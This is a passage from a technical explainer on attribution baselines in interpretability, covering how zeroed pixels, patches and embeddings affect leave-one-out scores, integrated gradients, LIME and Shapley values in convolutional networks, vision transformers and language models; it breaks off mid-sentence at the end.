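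Papers often leave the colour unclear. Petsiuk and colleagues describe RISE as dimming pixels until their intensity reaches zero, which suggests black. Brunke and colleagues point out that RISE multiplies the image after preprocessing, so the pixels fade to the average colour. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the baseline in its deletion test only as "zero for pixels". The paper uses a network from PyTorch's collection, which makes the average colour more likely, but the phrase itself could mean either.

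The code usually shows which colour zero produces. In PyTorch's tutorial, the normalisation comes before the occlusion, and a comment beside the baseline reads "0 corresponds to gray". Without such a comment, the smallest number in the array that the mask multiplies is a good clue. Negative numbers mean that the image has already been normalised in some way. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, zero is black, even when the code applies the mask immediately before calling the model, because some models normalise their input internally. Displaying one masked image after undoing the normalisation would also show the colour, and a paper could print that image.

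The choice between black and the average colour affects results. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, masked growing parts of ImageNet photographs and measured the accuracy of ResNet-50. They summarised each test by the area under the accuracy curve, which is the average accuracy as the masked share rises from nothing to the whole photograph. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels masked in random order, the area was 0.181 for black and 0.240 for the average colour. They tried three kinds of unit in three orders, and the average colour gave a larger area in all nine combinations. Both fillers hid the same pixels, so the gap comes from the filler. Black masking could also lead to a specific wrong label. When they blacked out the bird in photographs of prairie grouse, the network often labelled the photographs "black grouse".

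Brunke and colleagues found that changing the baseline also changes RISE maps. For one photograph of a bird, the map highlighted the left wing with one baseline and the feet with another. They chose their examples because the maps differed, so the examples don't indicate how often this happens. A black baseline can also give dark objects little or no credit, because setting their pixels to zero hardly changes them.

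### Edges that were not in the photograph

Zeroing a patch also creates a border around it. The early layers of convolutional networks contain filters that respond to edges. A simple one has the weights (−1, 1) and subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. In a uniform area where every pixel is 0.5, its response is

−1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.

If the experimenter zeroes the right-hand pixel, the response becomes −0.5. At the opposite edge of the patch, where the left-hand pixel is zero and the right-hand one is intact, the response is +0.5.

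| Row of pixels | Filter responses |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The original image and an all-black image contain no edges, but the partly zeroed image contains two. A leave-one-out score for the patch includes the effect of both edges, although no information about the subject has changed there.

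The strength of an edge depends on the difference between the filler and its surroundings. In the normalised red channel, black is −2.12, the average colour is 0 and white is about 2.25. An average-coloured patch therefore makes an edge of at most about 2.25, while a black patch makes an edge of 2.12 against average-coloured surroundings and 4.37 against white. This is probably one reason the average colour did less damage than black in the ResNet-50 tests. In a night scene, black would make the weaker edge.

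Balasubramanian and Feizi saw a similar effect in a real network, ResNet-50. When they zeroed a central square of a dog photograph at every layer, a line of high activity appeared along the top of the square. They suspect that the jump to zero triggered edge-sensitive filters. The line disappeared when they filled the area next to the border with averages of the neighbouring values. This result comes from a single image and network, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes a more serious effect, in which convolutional networks seem to base their answers on the pattern of masked squares.

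RISE softens the border with masks that fall from 1 to 0 over about 32 pixels, so in an area of value 0.5 each neighbouring pair differs by only about 0.016. This leaves a wide band of partly dimmed pixels from which the network can still detect some of the content. Another option is to fill the patch with random values, which *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) recommends as less likely to add a new feature by accident. Random values avoid a plain square, but the (−1, 1) filter would then respond to nearly every pair of pixels inside the patch.

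### What a vision transformer receives

A vision transformer handles an image much as BERT handles a sentence. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the standard design. The model cuts the image into squares, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into one token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens, plus an extra one from which the model reads its answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on models that combine images and language, writes the patch computation with a bias b:

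token j = W × (the 768 numbers in patch j) + b + position embedding j.

If all 768 numbers are zero, the first term disappears and the token is b + position embedding j. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write their formula without a bias, which leaves only the position embedding. The tokens for zeroed patches therefore differ only in their position embeddings. As in BERT, layer normalisation scales the vector to the usual size before the first attention step, and the other patches can attend to it as to any other token.

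This calculation holds only for zeros written after normalisation. A patch blacked out before normalisation becomes 256 copies of (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80), and the token also contains W times those numbers. In both cases the token is identical to that of a real patch of the same flat colour, so the model cannot distinguish a removed patch from a real one. A vision transformer can also run without the patch's token, so no filler is needed.

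The position of the square matters too. If it lines up with the model's patch grid, it replaces whole tokens, and no partly zeroed patch reaches the matrix W. The artificial edge from the convolutional example then doesn't arise at this stage, although later layers can still compare neighbouring patches. A window of 64 by 64 pixels that starts 8 pixels off the grid in both directions zeroes 9 patches completely and 16 in part, and each of those 16 contains an edge. Sliding a window in steps of 8 pixels mixes aligned and misaligned positions in a single map, so steps of 16 pixels would be cleaner for this kind of model.

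Dosovitskiy and colleagues also describe a hybrid model that takes its patches from the output of a convolutional network. In that model, zeroed pixels pass through convolutional filters and biases before reaching W, so the values W receives may not be zero.

### How the size of the unit changes the map

Ancona and colleagues compared patch sizes and found that only large grey squares gave a map centred on the main subject. Hiding one pixel of a dog's face leaves the face recognisable, so the output hardly changes, and any change may have little to do with the face. A large square can hide both eyes and the nose at once.

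They also tested whether single-pixel scores predict the effect of removing many pixels together. For a set S of n pixels, they compared

the sum of the single-pixel scores in S with f(x) − f(x with all of S set to zero).

They drew 100 random sets of each size n for each image and averaged the correlations over 1,000 images. For n = 1 the two quantities are equal by definition. In every experiment, the correlation fell steadily as n grew. They also proved that no single score per pixel can match the joint effect for every set unless the model behaves linearly. In one image of a handwritten digit, zeroing pixels in the order of their single-pixel scores changed the output fastest at first. After about 20 pixels, the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Single-pixel scores are therefore reasonable for finding a few influential pixels but a poor guide to the importance of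 a region.

Large squares lose detail because every pixel under a square gets the same score. Brunke and colleagues saw the same trade-off in RISE when they varied the grid from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 cells. In their two example photographs, finer grids gave more distinct peaks on the individual dogs.

Small units also create more edge for each pixel they remove. A 3-by-3-pixel square removes 9 pixels and has 12 pairs of neighbouring pixels across its border, or 1.33 pairs per pixel removed. The 45-pixel window removes 2,025 pixels and has 180 such pairs, or 0.09 per pixel removed. The filler's border therefore probably accounts for a larger share of a small square's score.

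The shape of the masked regions matters as well as their size. Balasubramanian and Feizi divided the same photographs into squares and into irregular segments, with roughly equal numbers of each. When regions were masked with the average colour in random order, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.240 for squares and 0.463 for one type of segment. Masking squares in random order even lowered accuracy more than masking the most important squares first, which gave an area of 0.374. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the resemblance of scattered squares to a maze or a crossword. Irregular masks can also mislead, because a mask that follows an object's outline leaves its silhouette behind. For example, a hole in the shape of sunglasses can still suggest sunglasses. An experimenter can compute the map with two sizes, and with both squares and segments, and trust most the regions that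 score highly each time.

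## When zero is a neutral value and when it is not

Many experimenters replace removed words or pixels with zeros because it is easy, but researchers have also argued that zero is a suitable value. Ancona and colleagues gave one such argument but called the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". These arguments are stronger for an all-zero input than for the partly zeroed inputs that ablation produces.

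### Networks that turn zeros into zeros

A typical layer multiplies its input by weights W, adds a bias b and applies an activation function f:

layer output = f(W × layer input + b).

If a layer's inputs and biases are all zero, its output is f(0), where f is the activation function. ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with 0) and tanh are common activation functions with f(0) = 0, so the next layer also receives zeros. If every layer behaves this way, each class gets a raw score, or logit, of 0 and therefore the same probability. Sigmoid and softplus instead pass on non-zero values, since f(0) is 0.5 for sigmoid and about 0.69 for softplus. Non-zero biases can also make the network's output non-zero, although Ancona and colleagues say that in practice it is often still close to zero.

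Models like Llama 2 have no biases and meet these conditions exactly. If an experimenter zeroes every embedding, including the start token's, the model gives every possible next token the same probability.

An ablation experiment, however, zeroes only some features. Consider a tiny network without a bias:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0) both give an output of 0, but (1, 0) gives 1. Zeroing only the second feature of (1, 1) therefore changes the output, while zeroing both features does not. Similarly, the edge filter described earlier responds to a partly zeroed row but not to an all-zero one.

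An input close to zero may not be neutral. In a network with only ReLU activations and no biases, halving every number in the input halves every logit. So the same class has the highest logit however dim the image becomes, and the classes tie only when the image is exactly zero.

The argument does extend to partly zeroed inputs if the model is linear, meaning its output is a constant plus a sum of separate terms a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …. Zeroing feature i then removes exactly aᵢxᵢ, whatever the other features are. Ancona and colleagues found that a shallow network that graded film reviews was nearly linear. The sum of the single-word scores predicted the effect of zeroing several words together about as well as possible, for almost any number of words. An LSTM trained on the same reviews reached the same accuracy, 87.3%, but did not behave linearly.

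### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommended the all-zero embedding as a baseline for text. They needed a baseline for integrated gradients, the method that the paper introduced. It moves the whole input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradients along the way:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for feature i along the line.

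To score a word, the experimenter adds the scores of all the numbers in its embedding. A simpler method, gradient × input, takes the gradient only at x and multiplies it by x, which implies a zero baseline.

The paper's example of why the average helps is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input scores the feature 0, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. From x = 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1.

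That score equals f(2) − f(0). The general property is completeness:

sum of all scores = F(x) − F(x′).

Software approximates the average with a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum to within 5% of the right-hand side, and they advise users to check that it is.

By completeness, the word scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the baseline. If the review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" scores 0.90 and the baseline text scores 0.50, the word scores add up to only 0.40. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline with an output near zero. This is natural for an image classifier with a thousand classes, where a uniform prediction gives each class a probability of 0.001. With two classes, a uniform prediction gives each class 0.5, so for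 sentiment the difference between the two logits is a better quantity to compare with zero.

The same paper points out that a baseline should carry no signal, as well as produce an output near zero. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" became zero, but the resulting baseline would still contain a microscope. The team therefore chose black images for photographs and zero vectors for text.

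Integrated gradients moves all the word embeddings together from the baseline to the input. For a translation model, the team's baseline zeroed every token except the start and end markers, so no step combined a zeroed word with intact neighbours. The team speculated that a rival method, which mixes features of the input with features of the baseline, would create some mixtures very different from the training data, and that these could distort the attributions. A leave-one-out experiment runs the model on such mixtures, so good results from a zero baseline in integrated gradients are weak evidence for zeroing one word at a time.

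### Which tokens lie near zero

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an all-zero embedding is not a valid text input. They use it because they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embedding vectors with small norms (lengths), so that in the limit a norm of zero corresponds to no importance. They don't report any measurements of norms.

Later measurements suggest a different interpretation for many language models: a zero embedding resembles that of a token that rarely or never appeared in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for such tokens, called "glitch tokens", in models' vocabularies. Many models keep separate embedding tables for reading tokens and for predicting them. In these models, a token that is absent from a training step has no effect on the output, so its input embedding gets no useful update. The embedding may still change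 through weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If each step shrinks it by 0.003%, about 5% of its original length is left after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the embedding keeps its starting value, which is usually small.

In these models, a small norm therefore suggests that a token was rare in training. Land and Bartolo checked this in OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that the norm closely tracked how often each token had occurred. They also tested whether models could repeat the suspect tokens. Given prompts that make it repeat ordinary tokens with high probability, Llama 3 8B assigned less than 1% probability to 556 of the 2,540 tokens tested. Glitch tokens can trigger garbled output, so an embedding near zero in these models is closer to representing an unfamiliar token than an unimportant one.

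Other models, including GPT-2 and the first Gemma models, use one table for both input and output embeddings. Every training step then pushes the embeddings of unseen tokens away from the model's average output vector, and Land and Bartolo expect these embeddings to end up pointing the same way. *To See the Unseen* (2026) found such a pattern in Gemma 3, whose vocabulary includes 99 deliberately unused tokens. In four pretrained models, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of unused tokens was 0.29 to 0.79, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for used tokens, where 1 would mean identical directions. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so these figures don't show whether the embeddings of unused tokens are close to zero.

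*BPE Gets Picky* (2024), which presents a method for choosing a model's vocabulary, gives the small-norm argument some support. It found small norms among both the rarest and the most frequent tokens. The paper suggests that the frequent ones are general-purpose tokens with less specific meanings, which is roughly what the argument predicts. But a common word can be decisive in a particular sentence. Removing "not", for example, can reverse the verdict of a review. Even where unimportant words do have small norms, the argument shows only that a zero vector resembles the embedding of an unimportant word.

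### Padding, mask and mean embeddings as baselines

Several teams have compared zero with other baselines for integrated gradients. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, used the padding token as the baseline and objected to the straight path from the baseline to the input, not to the baseline itself. Halfway between the padding token and "good", for example, the model receives a vector that may be far from any word's embedding. Their method bends the path to pass close to the embeddings of real words.

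*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) changes one word at a time and keeps the others intact. Ordinary integrated gradients changes all the words at once, so the intermediate sentences may mean something different from the original. Enguehard also used the mask token instead of the padding token as the baseline, arguing that an untrained padding embedding could happen to lie close to that of a meaningful word, while the mask token is trained to stand in for any word.

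The table gives comprehensiveness on short film reviews when the test removes the top 20% of words. Higher is better.

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized version | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential version | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

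Gradient × input, in the first row, uses neither token and scores the same in both conditions, so the test itself probably didn't change. Ordinary integrated gradients improved greatly with the mask token and overtook the discretized version, which suggests that the baseline mattered more than the distance between the path and actual words. The sequential version hardly changed, so the choice of baseline may matter less when only one word moves, as in a leave-one-out experiment, than when the whole text does.

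Enguehard describes the padding embedding as all zeros, which would make this a comparison of zero with the mask token. The padding embedding is not zero in every model, because training may update it, as Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) note in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*. They also measured a model's output at each baseline. For texts of one token, the output was 1.36 with the mask token and 1.40 with padding. At 10 tokens it was 0.48 and 0.97, and at 100 tokens 0.07 and 1.12. By the near-zero criterion, the mask token was clearly better for longer texts. They did not include the zero vector in the comparison, although they suggest using zero or padding for models such as GPT that have no mask token.

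Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, included zero in their comparison and reached the opposite conclusion about the mask token. They studied a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They filled the baseline with zeros, mask embeddings, padding embeddings or the mean of all the model's input embeddings, and kept the special tokens intact. On four collections of texts, the choice had only a small effect on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the mask token was consistently the worst and the other three were about equal. The model's output was also closer to zero at the zero baseline than at the mask baseline. Padding and the mean gave high outputs for long texts and did better than zero only for texts of about 10 to 20 tokens. The mask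 token's scores came closest to satisfying completeness, but zero was slightly behind, and the team chose zero.

Enguehard had also tested RoBERTa models and found that the mask token did much better than padding, so the architecture alone can't explain the disagreement. The tasks differed, and fine-tuning for a task can change how a model responds to each baseline.

Both comparisons judge attributions by removing words, so they again face the problem of what to put in place of the removed words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by inserting new tokens that determined the label into some of the training texts. They trained a model on the mixture of changed and unchanged texts and confirmed that it relied on the inserted tokens. An attribution method should then rank the inserted token first. The table shows how often integrated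 gradients did so when a single token determined the label.

| Model and baseline | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, zero | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| LSTM, unknown token | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT, zero | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| BERT, padding | 79% | 28% | 36% |
| BERT, mask | 71% | 99% | 69% |

A zero baseline worked almost perfectly for the LSTM but badly for BERT. The zero and padding baselines gave different results, which confirms that this BERT's padding embedding was not a zero vector. Using gradient length, which needs no baseline, identified BERT's planted token 99% of the time on each dataset.

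With BERT, integrated gradients from zero had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine of the team's tests, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. Layer normalisation may explain this, because it scales short vectors up to the usual size. If the path shrinks the whole vector that enters the normalisation, the first layer receives almost the same input until the path nearly reaches zero, and the steps in between add nothing. The completeness check would reveal this, because the scores would not add up to the change in output. If only the word embedding shrinks and the position embedding stays, the vector changes direction and the problem doesn't arise.

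### Models that never learned what a gap looks like

The argument for the mask token depends on training, and many language models have no such token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that autoregressive models, which predict each token from those before it, lack a natural baseline for absence. These models are trained on short and long texts, but not on texts with an empty position in the middle. A zero vector is therefore out-of-distribution, and the change in output reflects both what the word contributed and how the model extrapolates. Their own model is trained to fill in masked positions, which gives it a trained baseline.

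This is a good reason to distrust zero in such a model, but it doesn't show how large the error is. A network may respond only mildly to an input that was absent from its training data, so the experimenter has to measure the response.

BERT learns the mask token in pretraining, but fine-tuning for a task such as sentiment usually doesn't include it. Bastings and colleagues suggest this as one reason why LIME, which replaces random sets of words, often worked better with the unknown token than with the mask token. In a test on short reviews where two planted tokens together determined the label, LIME's precision was 88% with the unknown token and 62% with the mask token.

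### Features that are already zero

If xᵢ is already 0, setting it to zero doesn't change the input, so its leave-one-out score is f(x) − f(x) = 0. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is also 0, and gradient × input multiplies by xᵢ. All three methods therefore give the feature no credit, however much the output depends on it. Ancona and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguity in any baseline taken from the input space, because the same number can be a real measurement or a placeholder for a missing one.

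Suppose the Pomeranian is completely black and stands in front of a white wall, and the baseline is black. Every pixel of the dog scores zero. With integrated gradients, completeness makes the map more misleading. If the classifier gives "pomeranian" a probability of 0.90 for the photograph and 0 for a black image, the wall's scores must add up to 0.90. With a white baseline, the wall scores zero and the entire total comes from the dog.

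Changing the constant that replaces the pixels only changes which objects the method misses. After the usual normalisation, zero is the average colour, so an object of exactly that grey would get no credit. The same happens in text when a word's embedding is already zero, as it was for words missing from word2vec in the experiments of Arras and colleagues.

The map with the black baseline correctly shows how the photograph's differences from a black image affect the model's output. The photograph differs from a black image only at the wall, and the dog's outline is visible only because the wall is bright. It is a mistake to read the map as showing which pixels depict the dog.

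### Moving the zero point

Kindermans and colleagues drew attention in 2017 to a related problem, in which a shift in the input changes the attributions but not the predictions. Take a model with one input and a weight of 2:

f(x) = 2x.

For x = 0.3, the output is 0.6 and gradient × input is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Now add 1 to every input and lower the bias to compensate:

g(z) = 2z − 2, where z = x + 1.

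The same example becomes z = 1.3, and the output is still 0.6. The gradient is still 2, but gradient × input is now 2 × 1.3 = 2.6. The leave-one-out score with a zero baseline also rises from 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 to 0.6 − (−2) = 2.6. Integrated gradients from zero also gives 2.6.

The number 0 represents a different input in each model. For the second model, z = 0 corresponds to x = −1. If the experimenter moves the baseline along with the data, from 0 to 1, the score returns to 2 × (1.3 − 1) = 0.6. For images, the equivalent is to choose a colour first and then convert it to the numbers the model takes as input.

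This solution doesn't work for embeddings, because a zero vector has no description outside the model. In BERT, one could add the same vector c to every token embedding and subtract it from every position embedding. The classifier would give the same output for every text, because the model always adds the two embeddings together. But after zeroing a word, the vector left in its place would be the old one minus c. BERT's behaviour on texts therefore can't determine what its zero vector means, and where zero lies relative to the token embeddings depends on training details such as starting values and weight decay. Padding and mask tokens don't have this problem, since their embeddings would shift with the rest. A Llama-type model has no position embeddings or biases that could cancel the shift, so its zero is less arbitrary.

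### The question that a fixed baseline answers

Sundararajan and Najmi defend the use of a fixed baseline in baseline Shapley values, arguing that it defines a precise question about the model as a function, whether or not the baseline realistically represents missing features. To compute these values, the experimenter starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders.

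Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, and the input (1, 3). If we start from a baseline of (0, 0) and change the first feature to its input value, the output stays at 0. Changing the second feature then raises the output to 1, so the second feature gets the credit. In the other order, the first feature gets the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a score of ½. The table also shows two other methods and a second baseline.

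| Method | Scores from baseline (0, 0) | Scores from baseline (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Baseline Shapley values | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |

Each score is exact, and anyone who uses the same function, input and baseline will get the same result. Covert and colleagues favour replacing missing features with plausible values as the standard. This also requires a model of the data, and two teams may build different models.

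Replacing hidden features with plausible values can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model returns x₁ and never uses x₂, but the two are always equal in the data and average 0. For the input (1, 1), hiding x₁ alone has no effect, because the only plausible value for x₁ when x₂ is 1 is also 1. The Shapley calculation then gives each feature ½. With a fixed baseline of zero, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0, which correctly describes the function.

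To get that answer, the experimenter has to run the model on (0, 1), an input that never occurs in the data. That test is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know what a program does when a sensor returns zero. Someone who wants to know how much a classifier relied on "smartest" in a review also needs evidence that the model treats a zero vector like a missing word.

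## What image classifiers do with zeroed pixels

If a classifier treated zeroed pixels as absent, hiding an unimportant part of a photograph would hardly change its output, and hiding an important part would spread its predictions across plausible classes. In 2022 tests, ResNet-50 failed badly on both counts. Newer classifiers do better, though not all of them. Models that answer questions about images pose another problem because they can recognise that a picture is black.

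### Measuring the shift in predicted classes

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in predictions that comes from the filler and not from the lost information. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by counting how often a model predicts each class on intact inputs and on ablated ones. They compare the two sets of frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

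missingness bias = sum over classes c of q(c) × ln[q(c) / p(c)],

where p(c) is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of ablated inputs.

Suppose a model sorts photographs into dogs and cats and calls half of the intact ones dogs. After the experimenter blacks out random patches, it calls 90% of them dogs. The measure is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats,

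where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping p and q gives 0.51, so a paper should state the direction. With many classes, the sum becomes infinite if an ablated photograph lands in a class that the model never chose for an intact one. A large sample makes this less likely, and adding a small constant to every count prevents it.

The measure depends only on how often the model predicts each class. If the black patches changed every "dog" prediction to "cat" and every "cat" prediction to "dog", the frequencies would stay at 50/50 and the measure would be 0. The measure can also be positive when the filler does no harm. Suppose 60% of the photographs show dogs, the model classifies every photograph correctly, and the ablation then hides everything useful. The best guess is now "dog" every time, so the frequencies go from 60/40 to 100/0 and the measure is ln(1 / 0.6) =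 0.51 nats, although the model responded ideally. Averaging the predicted probabilities avoids this second problem, because a model that answered 60/40 for every ablated photograph would score 0.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues cut each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They removed the squares in random order, from most to least important, or from least to most important, judging importance by a ResNet-50's saliency map. They blacked out the squares for ResNet-50, but for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they dropped the squares' tokens from the computation.

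They measured the shift in predicted classes with entropy, which is high when predictions spread evenly over the classes. If all K classes are equally common on intact photographs, the KL measure equals ln K minus the entropy on ablated ones, so either can be computed from the other. As the black squares accumulated, ResNet-50's entropy fell steeply and its predictions became concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ViT-S's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes.

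Individual predictions showed the same pattern. ResNet-50's prediction changed quickly even when the least important squares were removed first, whereas ViT-S's prediction often stayed the same after large parts of the photograph were removed.

A changed answer may still be sensible, so the team also scored how closely the new class was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. When some squares were removed from a photograph of a flatworm, ViT-S called it a sea slug, which is wrong but reasonable for what was left. ResNet-50 called it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Once a quarter of the squares were removed, ResNet-50's new answers were largely unrelated to its original ones.

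Replacing black with the average colour, one random colour per photograph or a random colour for every pixel did little to reduce the bias. Blurring reduced it, but the team could still roughly recognise completely blurred photographs. Very large squares also reduced the bias. The pattern held for irregular segments and other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and Inception. The team also removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether each model still listed the same other objects. ResNet-50's list changed more often than ViT-S's.

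The main comparison varies both the network and the removal method, so it can't show which matters. In an appendix, the team blacked out squares for ViT-S too. ViT-S still showed far less bias than ResNet-50, though somewhat more than when tokens were dropped. Much of its advantage therefore came from the model rather than from dropping tokens. Black patches can still mislead a transformer. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain-scan classifier switching from "tumor" to "healthy" when irrelevant areas are blacked out.

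### LIME with eight baseline colours

LIME computes attributions from many random ablations, so every measurement involves the filler. Jain and colleagues ran 1,000 ablations per photograph, each hiding a random set of squares. They then fitted a linear formula that uses the set of visible squares to predict the logit of the original class. A square's attribution is its weight in that formula.

They repeated this with eight baseline colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of the k highest-ranked squares using Jaccard similarity, the number of squares in both lists divided by the number in either. Two random lists of 20 squares out of 196 would share about 2, giving a similarity of about 0.05. For ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed almost as little as random ones.

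Most of these colours, such as pure magenta, are ones few experimenters would choose, and the set doesn't include the average colour. Results for black and average grey might agree better than those for a typical pair. The results for ViT-S agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no colour.

The team then asked whether LIME's top squares mattered more to the model than others. They removed the top k squares and counted how many predictions survived, using four rankings:

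| Source of the ranking | Effect on ResNet-50 | Effect on ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| LIME on the same model | About the same as random | Most changed predictions |
| LIME on the same design, trained from another random start | About the same as random | Second most |
| LIME on the other design | About the same as random | Few |
| Random | Many changed predictions | Few |

For ResNet-50, the black squares did so much damage that their position hardly mattered. Its LIME attributions may still have been useful, because the test used the same filler as LIME and could have hidden a real difference between good and bad rankings. There is some support for this: when the team retrained both networks with half the squares missing, the retrained ResNet-50's own LIME ranking beat the other three. The disagreement between colours is a separate problem with the attributions themselves.

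An explanation method that learns a mask for each photograph, instead of sampling random masks, did no better than random on the original ResNet-50 either.

### Why a transformer can drop a patch

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, token dropping works as follows.

1. Cut the photograph into 196 patches and turn each into a token as usual.
2. Add the position embeddings, so that each token carries its place in the photograph.
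3. Delete the tokens of the removed patches. With 75 patches gone, 121 remain.
4. Keep the extra token from which the model reads its answer.
5. Run the remaining layers on the shorter list.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. If the experimenter deleted patches before numbering the rest, a patch from the bottom of the photograph could receive a position near the middle.

The model can process the shorter list of tokens because it applies the same learned matrices to each token, and attention computes a weighted average over whatever tokens are present. A removed patch receives no attention, unlike a zeroed one.

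A convolutional filter cannot drop a pixel the way a transformer can drop a token. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has nine learned weights for each colour, each tied to a fixed position relative to the centre. Leaving a missing pixel's term out of the filter's sum gives exactly the same result as setting the pixel to zero, and closing the gap would put distant pixels side by side. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) accordingly rules out token dropping for convolutional networks. It uses the method on transformers to find the patches behind a polyp diagnosis, repeatedly deleting the most influential token until the diagnosis changes.

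Token dropping also has limits. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch should be removed, so the misaligned 64-by-64 window from the earlier example removes all 25 patches it touches, or 6,400 pixels instead of 4,096. The model could still, in principle, detect the shape of the gap, because the remaining tokens include their positions. An input of 121 patches also differs from the training inputs, which always had 196. This mismatch seems to matter little for ViT-S, which behaved much the same after retraining with half its tokens missing.

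### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi designed layer masking to give convolutional networks something similar without retraining. The network carries the mask along with the image and applies it again at every layer:

1. Set the hidden region of the layer's input to zero.
2. Fill a border just inside the hidden region with the average of the neighbouring visible values. Repeat, one ring at a time, until the border is as wide as the filter.
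3. Apply the layer's filters.
4. Update the mask. A position in the output counts as visible if at least one of the inputs behind it was visible.
5. At the end, where the network averages each feature over the whole image, divide by the visible share.

The border prevents the artificial edges that zeroed patches create. In the earlier row of pixels with two zeros in the middle, step 2 fills the gap with 0.5, so the edge filter no longer responds. The last step corrects the scale. If a quarter of the positions are hidden and a feature averages 2 over the rest, a plain average over all positions gives 1.5, and dividing by 0.75 brings it back to 2.

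ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 70% with half the squares removed at random. The table adds layer masking to the earlier comparison of black and the average colour, again using the area under the accuracy curve for 16-by-16-pixel squares.

| Removal | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Average colour | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
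| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With layer masking, removing random squares no longer does more harm than removing the most important ones. This is better evidence that the network responds to the content of the squares than the higher accuracy alone is.

The border accounts for most of layer masking's improvement over the average colour. Averaged over all orders and kinds of segment, the area was 0.440 for the average colour and 0.560 for layer masking, but only 0.450 for layer masking with zeros in place of the border. Edges therefore seem to cause much of the problem in ResNet-50, although zeros inside the network can be unusual in other ways too.

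LIME also improved with layer masking. On 512 photographs, the team removed the 20 squares that LIME ranked highest and measured the remaining accuracy, where lower is better. Accuracy was 0.701 when LIME had used black to fill in missing squares, 0.609 with the average colour and 0.334 with layer masking. Layer masking did best even though the final removal used grey in all three cases, the same filler as the average-colour version.

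### Lost information or an artefact of the mask

The drop that an experimenter records for one photograph is the sum of two parts:

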